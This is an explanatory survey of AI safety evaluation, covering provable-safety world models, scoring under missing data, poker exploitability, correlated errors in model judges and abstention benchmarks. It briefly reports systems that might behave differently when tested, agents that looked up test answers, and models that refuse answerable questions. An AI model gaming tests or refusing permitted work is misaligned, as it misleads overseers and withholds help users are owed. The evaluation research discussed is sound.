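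In complicated surroundings there may be no good compromise. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue that a model has to be so wide to include every rare case that the risk it can prove is too high to be useful. They propose combining proof with statistics:

f(x) = 0 for every x in Ω, and E[f(x), x outside Ω] < θ

Here x is a situation, and f(x) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 otherwise. Ω is the set of situations covered by a proof, and θ is the most that all other situations may add to the failure rate. Suppose 95% of the robot's crossings are on dry roads with a clear view, where a proof applies, and the robot fails on at most 2% of the others. Its overall failure rate is then at most 0.1%.

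That 2% would have to allow for sampling error, for differences between the real robot and a simulated one, and for differences between real and simulated streets. He and his colleagues say the last of these is hard to measure. Their proposal would reduce the number of situations that need a proof, but the makers would then depend on an accurate simulator for the situations they understand least.

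### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should provide quantitative safety guarantees for very capable AI systems, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They argue that testing cannot supply these guarantees, because testers can miss serious faults. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Test results are also reliable only if use is similar to testing, which would not be the case if a system could recognise a test and behave differently. They draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but with a better theory of structures engineers reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

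Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and where knowledge is lacking it should allow too many possibilities rather than too few. It can describe sensors precisely while describing people only loosely. For human behaviour, they suggest allowing any action within a stated set, so that a proof would hold whichever of those actions a person took.

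Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for open settings. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard to obtain. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that some proposals would need biological models far beyond current science. Human psychology may be even harder to model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by one of its proponents, asked how anyone would construct a model that covers every way an AI system might exploit a person's psychology. Modelling a person's reactions as unrestricted choices helps little, because reactions to persuasion have no clear equivalent of the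 physical limit on a pedestrian's speed, and a set broad enough to include all of them would also include the harmful ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Agustín Martínez Suñé, answering Dickson, makes the related point that the approach requires a known failure rate, not a zero one. This answers the charge that proponents promise certainty. But with an ε of 0.001, the guarantee falls from 90% over 100 steps to 37% over 1,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which may be as hard as building the model in an open setting.

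They also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is only partly convincing, because a dangerous system needs to predict the results of just one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover everything the system might do. People might also be unable to inspect the system's own model of the world.

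Their most general reply is that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write one, but the beliefs may still be false. The reply also leaves out an advantage of testing, which is that it can reveal effects nobody thought to model. For example, a trial on a street that happened to be flooded would show that the robot crosses slowly in water.

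The two sides agree on some points. An advocate of provably safe AI accepted most of Dickson's specific criticisms, but expected AI systems to become much more mathematically sophisticated within a decade. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and describes them as still challenging to construct.

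### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Dalrymple originally led Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to put these ideas into practice. The programme had planned to fund a team to develop the AI capabilities it needed. ARIA (2025) said in November that it had stopped this planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected many of those capabilities to arrive soon without the programme's help.

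In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann (2026), the current director, says that ARIA has moved the £18 million meant for that research into open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents could use to write models, specifications and proofs. The programme was also meant to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a process that verifies the system's safety first. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

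Formal verification has a good record in that field. In HACMS, a US defence research programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. One of these components was seL4, the core of an operating system. Software is well suited to proof because engineers can often describe precisely what a program receives and what each instruction does. Ammann attributes the change of plan to faster AI progress and to politics, not to the criticism of world models. Starting with software still avoids much of that criticism, but the criticism will apply again if the programme moves on to energy, transport and medical devices, as Ammann hopes.

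Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to understand and check. AI agents might soon be able to prove with little effort that the delivery robot's code follows the seven-second rule, but that proof would not establish how drivers react to the robot.

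## Scoring a system when inputs or correct answers are missing

A proof covers only what engineers put in their model, so the robot's makers also have to test the robot and score the results. Scoring is harder when the robot lacked information it needed, or when nobody knows what the right decision was.

### The best attainable score

Suppose the makers drop the rule that the robot must walk on when a parked van hides part of the road. In their records, the road behind such vans is clear 70% of the time. If nothing the robot can sense shows whether a car is coming, its best guess is always "clear", which will be right 70% of the time, and better software can't improve on that.

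The lowest possible error rate, called the Bayes error, is 30% here, but it depends on what the input contains. Suppose half of the vans are on quiet streets, where the road is clear 95% of the time, and half are on busy streets, where it is clear 45% of the time. A robot whose input includes its location can answer "clear" on quiet streets and "not clear" on busy ones, and will be right 75% of the time. An evaluator who sees a score of 70% should check what information the robot had before blaming its software.

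A bad policy can also have high accuracy. Suppose the makers value crossing a clear road at +1, crossing into traffic at −100 and waiting at 0. The robot can also edge forward to look round the van, which subtracts 0.2 for lost time, and then cross only if the road is clear.

| Policy beside a van | Accuracy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 70% | −29.3 |
| Wait | 30% | 0 |
| Look, then decide | 0% if looking counts as no answer | +0.5 |

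The payoff for crossing at once is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−100) = −29.3. This is by far the worst policy, yet it has the highest accuracy, because accuracy treats both kinds of mistake alike. Looking first is a form of abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer or asking for missing information instead of guessing. If abstentions count as errors, looking first scores zero even though it is the best policy. A language model that asks for a missing detail can be scored zero for the same reason. David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, warns that different measures of performance can lead to completely different classification rules, so choosing the wrong measure can be about as bad as a mistake can get.

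The value of information is how much having it before deciding improves the average payoff. Without a view of the road, the robot's best policy is to wait, for a payoff of 0. With a perfect view, its average payoff would be 0.7, so the view is worth 0.7. Edging forward to get the view reduces the payoff by 0.2, leaving a gain of 0.5. If the robot misses one approaching car in 100 when it edges forward, the gain falls to 0.2. If it misses more than one in 60, it should wait instead.

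To choose between these actions in other places, the robot needs a probability that the road is clear. With these payoffs and a perfect view, it should wait if the probability is below 20%, cross at once if it is above 99.8%, and otherwise look. A system is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a robot that reported 70% beside every van would be calibrated without distinguishing quiet streets from busy ones.

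A stricter test compares the reported probability q with the true probability p in each case, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The result is zero only if q equals p. When p is 0.7, a report of 0.5 scores 0.08 and a report of 0.99 scores 0.78, so overconfidence scores much worse than admitting ignorance.

Evaluators normally can't calculate the correct probability for a real case, because the case happens only once and a single outcome doesn't reveal how likely it was. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated worlds. In each world, a fixed rule determines the outcome from a set of factors, and an AI model reads a memo that reveals only some of them. Because the researchers wrote the rule, they can calculate the exact probability for every memo. For one memo about a research paper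 under review, the chance of acceptance is 86%, so even the best possible prediction from that memo would be wrong for 14% of such papers.

Knowing the limit also helps expose cheating. Agents that looked up the test answers could reach 100% accuracy, but when Dai and colleagues scored the same predictions against the true probabilities, average accuracy was below the best attainable. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) suggests a similar check for real data, since a score near or above the limit may mean the model trained on the test set. If the robot scored 90% on 1,000 van crossings, chance could not explain it, and the makers would have to find out what extra information the robot had.

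On real data the limit has to be estimated, and the estimate can be poor. In two of the three simulated worlds, a common method often overestimated the Bayes error even with 4,000 examples. An evaluator who relied on it might wrongly conclude that a good score came from cheating, or stop improving a system that could still do better.

### Records with missing entries

Suppose the robot has a sensor that measures the speed of the nearest vehicle, and 100 of 1,000 records from the kerb have no reading. The road was clear in 720 of the 900 complete records (80%) but in only 20 of the 100 incomplete ones (20%), because spray from passing cars blocks the sensor. A missing reading is therefore evidence that the road is not clear. If the makers delete the incomplete records, the robot will learn that the road is clear 80% of the time, and may apply this figure when the sensor gives no reading and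 the correct figure is 20%.

Other gaps are less informative. If a loose cable causes gaps unrelated to anything on the road, statisticians call the readings "missing completely at random". If the sensor fails only in rain and the log records the rain, the readings are "missing at random", because the recorded data explain the gaps. Gaps caused by spray are harder to handle because they depend on the traffic the sensor failed to measure.

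A common remedy is to fill each gap with an average. Muller, Scornet and Josse (2025), in *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works*, show that this can give wrong probabilities even if the gaps are completely random, because probabilities do not rise in a straight line with the inputs. For example, suppose the chance that the road is clear is

1/(1 + e^−(2 + v))

where v is a missing reading that is equally likely to be 3 or −3. Filling in the average, 0, gives a probability of 88%. The correct method is to average the probabilities for the two possible readings, 99% and 27%, which gives 63%. With these figures, someone who filled in the average would think the road much safer than it is.

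Muller and colleagues study the alternative of fitting a separate prediction rule for each combination of missing entries. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such a rule can always come within about four percentage points of the best possible probabilities. The main assumption is that the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution within each combination, and the approximation gets worse when they are skewed. The proof covers some cases in which the gaps are informative. Ten sensors have 1,024 possible combinations of gaps, but in real data a few combinations usually account for most records. In the experiments, filling in averages was a reasonable baseline for small datasets, and separate rules worked well for large ones. The best results came from a slower method that fills each gap several times with different plausible values.

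Engineers may also know why a reading is missing. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) builds classifiers that use experts' knowledge of which sensor gaps and non-detections to expect under each possible answer. The robot's sensor engineer could explain the effect of the spray before anyone collected 1,000 records. With or without such knowledge, evaluators should score complete and incomplete records separately, because a robot can score well overall and still fail whenever its sensor gives no reading.

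### Hidden cards with known rules

Poker players also have to act without seeing everything, but they know the rules completely. In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a game for two players with fixed bet sizes, neither player sees the other's cards. Both know which cards are in the pack, which moves are legal and what every outcome pays. A computer can therefore work out how badly a strategy could do. A strategy's exploitability is

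v − min u(s, t)

Here v is the average result that perfect play guarantees, and u(s, t) is the average result of strategy s against an opponent's strategy t. The minimum is over every possible t, so exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of perfect play against the opponent that does best against it.

In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) reported a near-perfect strategy for heads-up limit hold'em, which has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Their program, Cepheus, improved its strategy by repeatedly playing against itself, which took 68.5 days on 200 machines. The strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game.

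In an extended version of the article, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) explain why they consider this essentially solved. They imagine a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand typically varies by about five big blinds, so even after that many hands there would be a 1-in-20 chance that luck hid an average loss of one thousandth of a big blind per hand.

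Hidden facts alone do not prevent a guarantee. The guarantee for Cepheus covers opponents it has never met, because the rules list everything an opponent can do. A car behind a van is hidden just as an opponent's card is, but nobody has a complete list of what traffic can do or how often each thing happens.

Poker also shows that average results can mislead. The 2009 program Hyperborean did no worse against Cepheus than its 2008 predecessor, losing 19 thousandths of a big blind per game compared with 23, but its exploitability rose from 267 thousandths to 441. An opponent who knew its weaknesses could have won more than 20 times as much as Cepheus did. Evaluators who had only the match results would have missed this. Similarly, the robot's failure rate in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how it would do against someone trying to make it fail.

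Even when the rules are fully known, the calculation may be too large. In no-limit poker, where players choose the size of their bets, researchers can't feasibly calculate exact exploitability. They can instead search for a good counter-strategy, whose winnings give a minimum for exploitability. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) used such a search to show that leading programs were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a program that the same search failed to beat. This is encouraging, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how much a better counter-strategy could win.

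### Scoring when some answers are unknown

Suppose reviewers look at 1,000 of the robot's decisions at the kerb. They can establish the correct answer for 700 of them, and the robot was right in 630. If the robot was wrong in all the other 300, its accuracy was 63%. If it was right in all of them, its accuracy was 93%. In general, if reviewers check a share c of the decisions and find that a share a of those are right, then

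ac ≤ accuracy ≤ ac + (1 − c)

The width of the range is the share of decisions that nobody checked, so reviewing another 10,000 decisions in the same way would still leave a range of about 30 percentage points. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, trace this type of bound to Manski's work in 1989. In one of their examples, 54.4% of the people who answered a 2024 US election poll supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of those approached had answered. Without further assumptions, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

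Even a range this wide can settle a decision. If the robot's makers require 95% accuracy, these 1,000 decisions fall short even if all 300 unchecked ones were correct. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran tried worst-case bounds for incomplete surveys in 1953 and abandoned them because they were often very conservative. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, replies that weak assumptions can win wide agreement and avoid the disputes that strong ones cause.

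The makers can narrow the range by assuming more about those cases:

| Assumption about the 300 unchecked decisions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63% to 93% |
| The robot was no more accurate than in the checked ones | 63% to 90% |
| It was also at most 20 percentage points less accurate | 84% to 90% |
| It was exactly as accurate | 90% |

The last assumption gives the most precise answer but is the hardest to believe. Manski calls this tradeoff the "law of decreasing credibility". Dominitz and Manski find that machine-learning researchers mostly assume, if only implicitly, that data are missing at random when they delete incomplete cases or fill in missing values.

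The statistician Donald Rubin argued that this assumption becomes more plausible as researchers record more about each case, because the recorded facts are then more likely to explain why some answers are missing. Manski replies that no general principle supports this, and that adding a variable can make a true assumption false. Rubin's argument is reasonable if the makers know why reviewers skipped a case and have recorded the reason, but recording many other facts about the crossing is a poor substitute for that.

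The 700 checked decisions are a fair sample if reviewers worked in random order and ran out of time, but if they skipped decisions with unclear footage, they probably left out the hardest ones. In *Informative Label Missingness in Multiclass Classification Information Geometry and Excess Risk* (2026), missing labels were concentrated among cases that were much harder to classify. *Performance of weakly-supervised electronic health record-based phenotyping methods in rare-outcome settings* (2026) reports that leaving out patients without usable predictions made several methods look better than they were. The effect was small, but fewer than 2% of predictions were missing for the methods the paper mentions, compared with 30% of the answers for the robot.

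Earlier decisions can also determine which correct answers are available. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it gave them a loan, and a hospital may discover a disease only in patients whom a doctor chose to test. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The problem also affects the robot. If it waits beside a van and then walks away, its makers may never learn whether it could have crossed.

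Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for such selection, and for differences between the population that supplied the data and the one in which people will use the model. For selection, the basic idea is to give more weight to the kinds of case that reviewers seldom checked. Suppose the robot's 1,000 decisions divide like this:

| Situation | Decisions | Checked | Right among those checked |
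|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 600 | 550 | 528 (96%) |
| Parked van | 400 | 150 | 102 (68%) |

Reviewers checked most of the easy decisions and fewer than half of the hard ones. Weighting the easy and hard groups by their shares of all decisions gives 0.6 × 96% + 0.4 × 68%, or about 85%, instead of 90%.

This correction works only if every kind of case had some chance of being checked and if, within each kind, checking was unrelated to whether the robot was right. The makers can partly test the first condition by looking for rows with no checked decisions. Ulichney and Coston point out that the second can't be tested directly from the data. It would be false if the log didn't record the type of street and reviewers checked van crossings mainly on shopping streets with extra cameras, where traffic is slow. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026)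 considers a similar case, in which a judge or other decision-maker sees facts that nobody recorded. In that case, researchers can get only a range from the data unless they make more assumptions.

The best remedy is to collect some of the missing answers. The makers could choose 50 of the 300 unchecked decisions at random and try harder to check them, for instance by asking nearby shops for camera footage. If the robot was right in 35 of the 50, its overall accuracy was about 84%, with a typical error of about two percentage points.

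### Tests that need no known answer

Sometimes nobody can supply the correct answer. A test oracle is a way to determine whether an output is correct, and testers who lack a good one face the test oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to 1978. They also discuss programs that people write because they don't know the answer. Testers can still check such programs by comparing several outputs with one another.

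Metamorphic testing checks how the output should change when the input changes. Suppose a program is meant to calculate eˣ. A tester may not know e to the power 0.3, but does know that

e^0.3 × e^−0.3 = 1

If the program's two outputs don't multiply to 1, allowing for rounding, the program is wrong. Barr and colleagues describe similar tests for search engines, in which a search for pages matching either of two queries should find at least as many pages as a search for one of them. For programs whose outputs vary at random, testers can compare statistics over many runs.

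A wrong program can pass these tests. One that calculates 2ˣ by mistake also gives two outputs that multiply to 1. For the robot's vehicle detector, testers could mirror a street picture left to right and check that the number of vehicles stays the same. A detector that never reports a vehicle would pass every time. Adding a car to a picture of an empty road would catch it, because the number should rise by one. Testers therefore need some changes that should alter the output as well as some that should not.

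The expected relation can also be wrong. *Open issues of validating AI components* notes that many parts of a driverless car lack a clear specification, and gives the example of testing whether a system recognises an object whatever its orientation. This test makes sense for a fallen bicycle, but rotating a road sign with an arrow changes its meaning, so a system that reads the arrow correctly would fail.

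In differential testing, engineers give the same input to two or more systems and look for disagreements. If two systems disagree about a question with one correct answer, at least one is wrong. Barr and colleagues describe comparing versions written by separate teams or in different programming languages, and comparing a new version with an old one. But two vehicle detectors trained on the same summer pictures may both miss a white van in snow, and engineers will then see no disagreement.

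Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If the detectors miss vehicles with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both miss the same vehicle is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the first detector misses 10% of vehicles and the second misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same 0.5% of vehicles, so the first detector catches 90% of the vehicles the second misses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both miss the same 2.5% or so, and the first catches about half of the vehicles the second misses. In the worst case, both miss the same 5%, and the first catches none of the vehicles the second misses.

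### Language models as judges

AI developers often use a language model to grade another model's outputs, which is much cheaper than asking people. The robot's makers could use one to review the footage of their 300 unchecked decisions. Its grades would fill the gaps in the data, but the footage doesn't show what is behind the van, so the grader has the same best attainable score as any other system with that footage. A grader that shares errors with the system it grades is especially misleading, because it marks those errors as correct.

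Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors by asking 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, whether claims were true. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that up to 37% of the claims that a pair of models both accepted were false.

They also propose a check that needs no correct answers. A tester asks about two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models both do so, they share an error. Suppose two models share errors on 10 of 100 such pairs and both contradict themselves on six of those. The check detects those six errors but misses the other four, because at least one of the models consistently chose the wrong claim and its answers look just like those of a model that is right. The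 check revealed between 30% and 78% of shared errors in the models' written answers, and it finds least in models that are consistently wrong.

Using models from different companies may do little to reduce the mistakes they share. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answers. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family, so replacing an accurate judge with a less accurate one from another company could make the scoring worse.

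Larger panels help less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. To measure how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

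The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Standard methods of weighting the votes recovered little of the difference.

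Kohli chose many sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the supposed errors may be defensible readings, though probably not all of them. Every judge was wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and about half of these errors were mistaken reports of a contradiction, which suggests a shared bias. The models are also no longer the best available, and newer ones may be more accurate. But Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

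A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which return a decision instead of writing text. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when given instructions meant to prevent those errors. Possible causes include similar training, unwritten grading conventions and disagreement among the human graders, but the data were not enough to tell them apart.

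These studies mostly compare judges with one another on fixed questions. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated when one model judges text another wrote, which is how developers usually use model judges.

The robot's makers would therefore still need people to check a random sample of a model judge's verdicts. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the system it judges, no statistical correction can reduce the number of trusted answers needed by more than half. If the makers would otherwise need people to check 50 decisions, they would still need people to check at least 25 with such a judge.

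## Testing language models and agents on incomplete tasks

Suppose the robot's makers add a language model that turns customers' messages into delivery instructions. Some messages, such as "bring it round this evening", will be underspecified tasks, meaning that their instructions omit or blur something needed to do the task as intended. The makers could test the model on real messages like this, but they often wouldn't know what the customer meant, so they would have nothing to score the model's output against. It is easier to start from a complete message and take something out.

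### Building the test

The complete message might be: "Bring my order to 12 Mill Lane before six. If I'm out, leave it with the neighbour at number 14. Don't open the garden gate, because the dog gets out." The test makers write versions that each change one item and keep the complete message as the reference. Before running any of them, they write down the right response to each.

| Version | What the message now contains | Right response |
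|---|---|---|
| Complete | Everything | Deliver |
| No house number | "Bring my order to Mill Lane" | Ask for the number |
| Blurred deadline | "Bring my order this evening" | Choose a time, tell the customer and deliver |
| No neighbour | Nothing about what to do if the customer is out | Deliver, but bring the order back if nobody answers |
| No gate rule | Nothing about the gate or the dog | Depends on the robot's standing rules |

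The makers need to decide this in advance because almost any response can look reasonable afterwards. They also need a category for cases like the blurred deadline, which is too minor to ask about but still too important to guess silently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which tests agents that research a topic and write a report, sorts responses to vague requests by whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the vagueness.

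The gate is harder to score. If a standing rule requires the robot to ask before opening any gate, the model should ask. Without such a rule, the model has no information about the dog, and a tester who marked it down for opening the gate would be penalizing it for something the customer left out.

Agents can sometimes complete a task when part of its instructions is missing, and the surest way to find out is to have them try. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) take tasks in office work, programming and tool use, delete one or two pieces of each instruction, and have agents attempt every version several times. If no attempt succeeds, they call the missing piece critical. If all succeed, agents can evidently work it out. A deletion can also create a different but valid task. Removing the ages from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "find all users", which an agent can do correctly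 and still fail the original test.

Pu and colleagues made 233 versions of office tasks this way. Agents always failed 146, had mixed results on 54 and always succeeded on 15, and 18 were new tasks. A tester who assumed that every deletion made the task impossible would have been wrong about more than a third of the versions. Testers using this method can still mistake a hard task for an incomplete one. Even with full instructions and three attempts, agents completed only 54% to 69% of the office tasks, so they may have failed some of the 146 versions for reasons unrelated to the deletion.

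### Why the complete version must be run too

A model that answers every message with a question would get full marks on the version without a house number and fail only on the complete version, where it doesn't need to ask.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to test only the incomplete version of a task. It gives eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, both with the correct option and with a wrong one in its place. ChatGPT Astra abstained about 74% of the time when the correct option was missing, but also 63% of the time when it was there. That increase of 11 percentage points was the largest of any model, and the average was about 5. Most of the 74% therefore reflects a general reluctance to answer, though some abstentions on the complete version are reasonable, since a model may not know the answer even when it is listed.

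*CLEAT* (2026), on training agents to ask for clarification, finds that methods can differ a lot in how well they tell vague instructions from clear ones, even when they ask about vague instructions roughly equally often. Testers should therefore report how often a system asks or abstains on the vague and clear versions of tasks, and the difference between the two rates.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

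*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025) is the usual starting point for testing models on incomplete questions, as opposed to tasks that need actions. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. For three mathematics and science datasets, *AbstentionBench* created incomplete versions by deleting everything before the final question, and kept the complete versions for comparison.

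Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at it. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. When one of them had more room to reason, its accuracy on complete questions rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the training is responsible, because it rewards definite correct answers. Their scores came from a language model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time, which is accurate enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

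The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often this happens. Their detection rate is the share of incomplete questions for which the model's working mentions that something is missing. The abstention rate is the share for which the final answer declines to commit. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that a model abstains once it has noticed a gap:

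abstention after detection = abstention rate ÷ detection rate

The division is valid only if models never abstain without noticing the gap. People checked 200 abstentions and found no exceptions.

The models that Gu and colleagues first tested did well on complete questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of incomplete ones. One, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, noticed 52.9% of the gaps but abstained on only 21.1% of the questions. It therefore answered three out of five of the questions in which it had noticed something missing.

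Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for abstaining on incomplete questions and answering complete ones correctly, raised the Qwen model's abstention rate to 63.6%. The paper gives the model's detection rate as 77.8% in the text and 69.4% in the results table. The model therefore still answered about 8% or 18% of the questions in which it had noticed a gap, depending on which figure is right. Training may not have been necessary for this improvement, since an instruction to check for missing information before answering raised the untrained model's abstention rate to 65.8%.

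Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a similar gap with a different method. They asked ten older models to judge whether questions were ambiguous, and most correctly identified about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the same models had to answer the questions, even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that the models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. This is probably right, though the 60% to 80% figure overstates how well they recognise it, because most also called many clear questions ambiguous.

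### Training models to stop

In Gu and colleagues' remedy, judge-then-solve, the model decides whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model lists the information given and what must be found, checks whether anything is missing, and writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning immediately and explain what is missing.

The model first learns this format from 1,091 examples. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it earns points for keeping to the format and for a final response that matches its own verdict. It also earns points for the outcome:

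| Question | Abstains | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | +1 | Not possible | 0 |
| Complete | −1 | +1 | 0 |

These points determine how suspicious a model should be before it abstains. Let p be the probability that a question is incomplete, and c the chance of answering it correctly if it is complete. Abstaining earns p − (1 − p) points on average, and answering earns (1 − p)c. Abstaining is therefore better when

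p > (1 + c)/(2 + c)

The threshold is always between one half and two thirds. A model that is certain it could solve the complete version should answer even if it puts the chance that something is missing at 60%. That may be fine for a mathematics exercise but would be reckless for a robot beside a parked van, where a wrong crossing does a hundred times as much harm as a right one does good. Developers who use this method should set the points according to how much harm each mistake would do in their application.

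Judge-then-solve nearly closed the gap between noticing and abstaining:

| Model | Gaps noticed | Abstained on incomplete questions | Answered complete questions | Complete questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, before | 45.3% | 18.6% | 100% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 14B, after | 88.7% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Qwen 30B, before | 52.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 30B, after | 72.9% | 72.4% | 94.7% | 93.4% |

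The Qwen model still missed more than a quarter of the gaps, so its remaining problem is detection. Both models also began to refuse questions they could have answered. The size of this tradeoff, which Gu and colleagues call mild, depends on how common incomplete questions are. At the DeepSeek model's rates, if 50 of every 1,000 customer messages were incomplete, training would prevent about 35 unsupported answers and cause about 72 needless refusals. Training would then be worthwhile only if an unsupported answer did at least twice as much harm as a needless refusal. If half the messages were incomplete, training would prevent about 350 unsupported answers and cause about 38 needless refusals.

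Another approach is to reward models for stopping soon after they notice a gap. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models with 83 people. The people took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones, while the models' working tended to be longer for unanswerable ones. The models needed at most about the first quarter of that working to identify what was missing. The reward for each response is

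0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

Here a is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong, n is the number of sentences in the working, and k is the number of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 5 and correctly abstains after sentence 20 scores 0.625. If it stops after sentence 6 instead, it scores about 0.92. A model could also raise its score by delaying the first mention, but Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that the models generally shortened their working instead.

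The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Correct abstention rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points according to the results section, or 14.7% according to the abstract, and the models' working became 44% shorter. Accuracy on complete questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points when the researchers only penalised length. Rewarding correct responses without an efficiency term also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points, so the clearest benefit of the new reward is shorter working. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller on questions from other sources.

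Getting a model to abstain is also easy. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), training on a single example took a small model from never abstaining on one kind of incomplete mathematics problem to always abstaining. Getting a model to abstain only when it should is much harder. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) estimates the probability that each question is unanswerable and makes the model decline when that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a Qwen model declined 89% of unanswerable questions and 73% of answerable ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowered these rates to 78% and 48%. The model then refused fewer answerable questions but answered more unanswerable ones, and changing the threshold could not reduce both errors at once.

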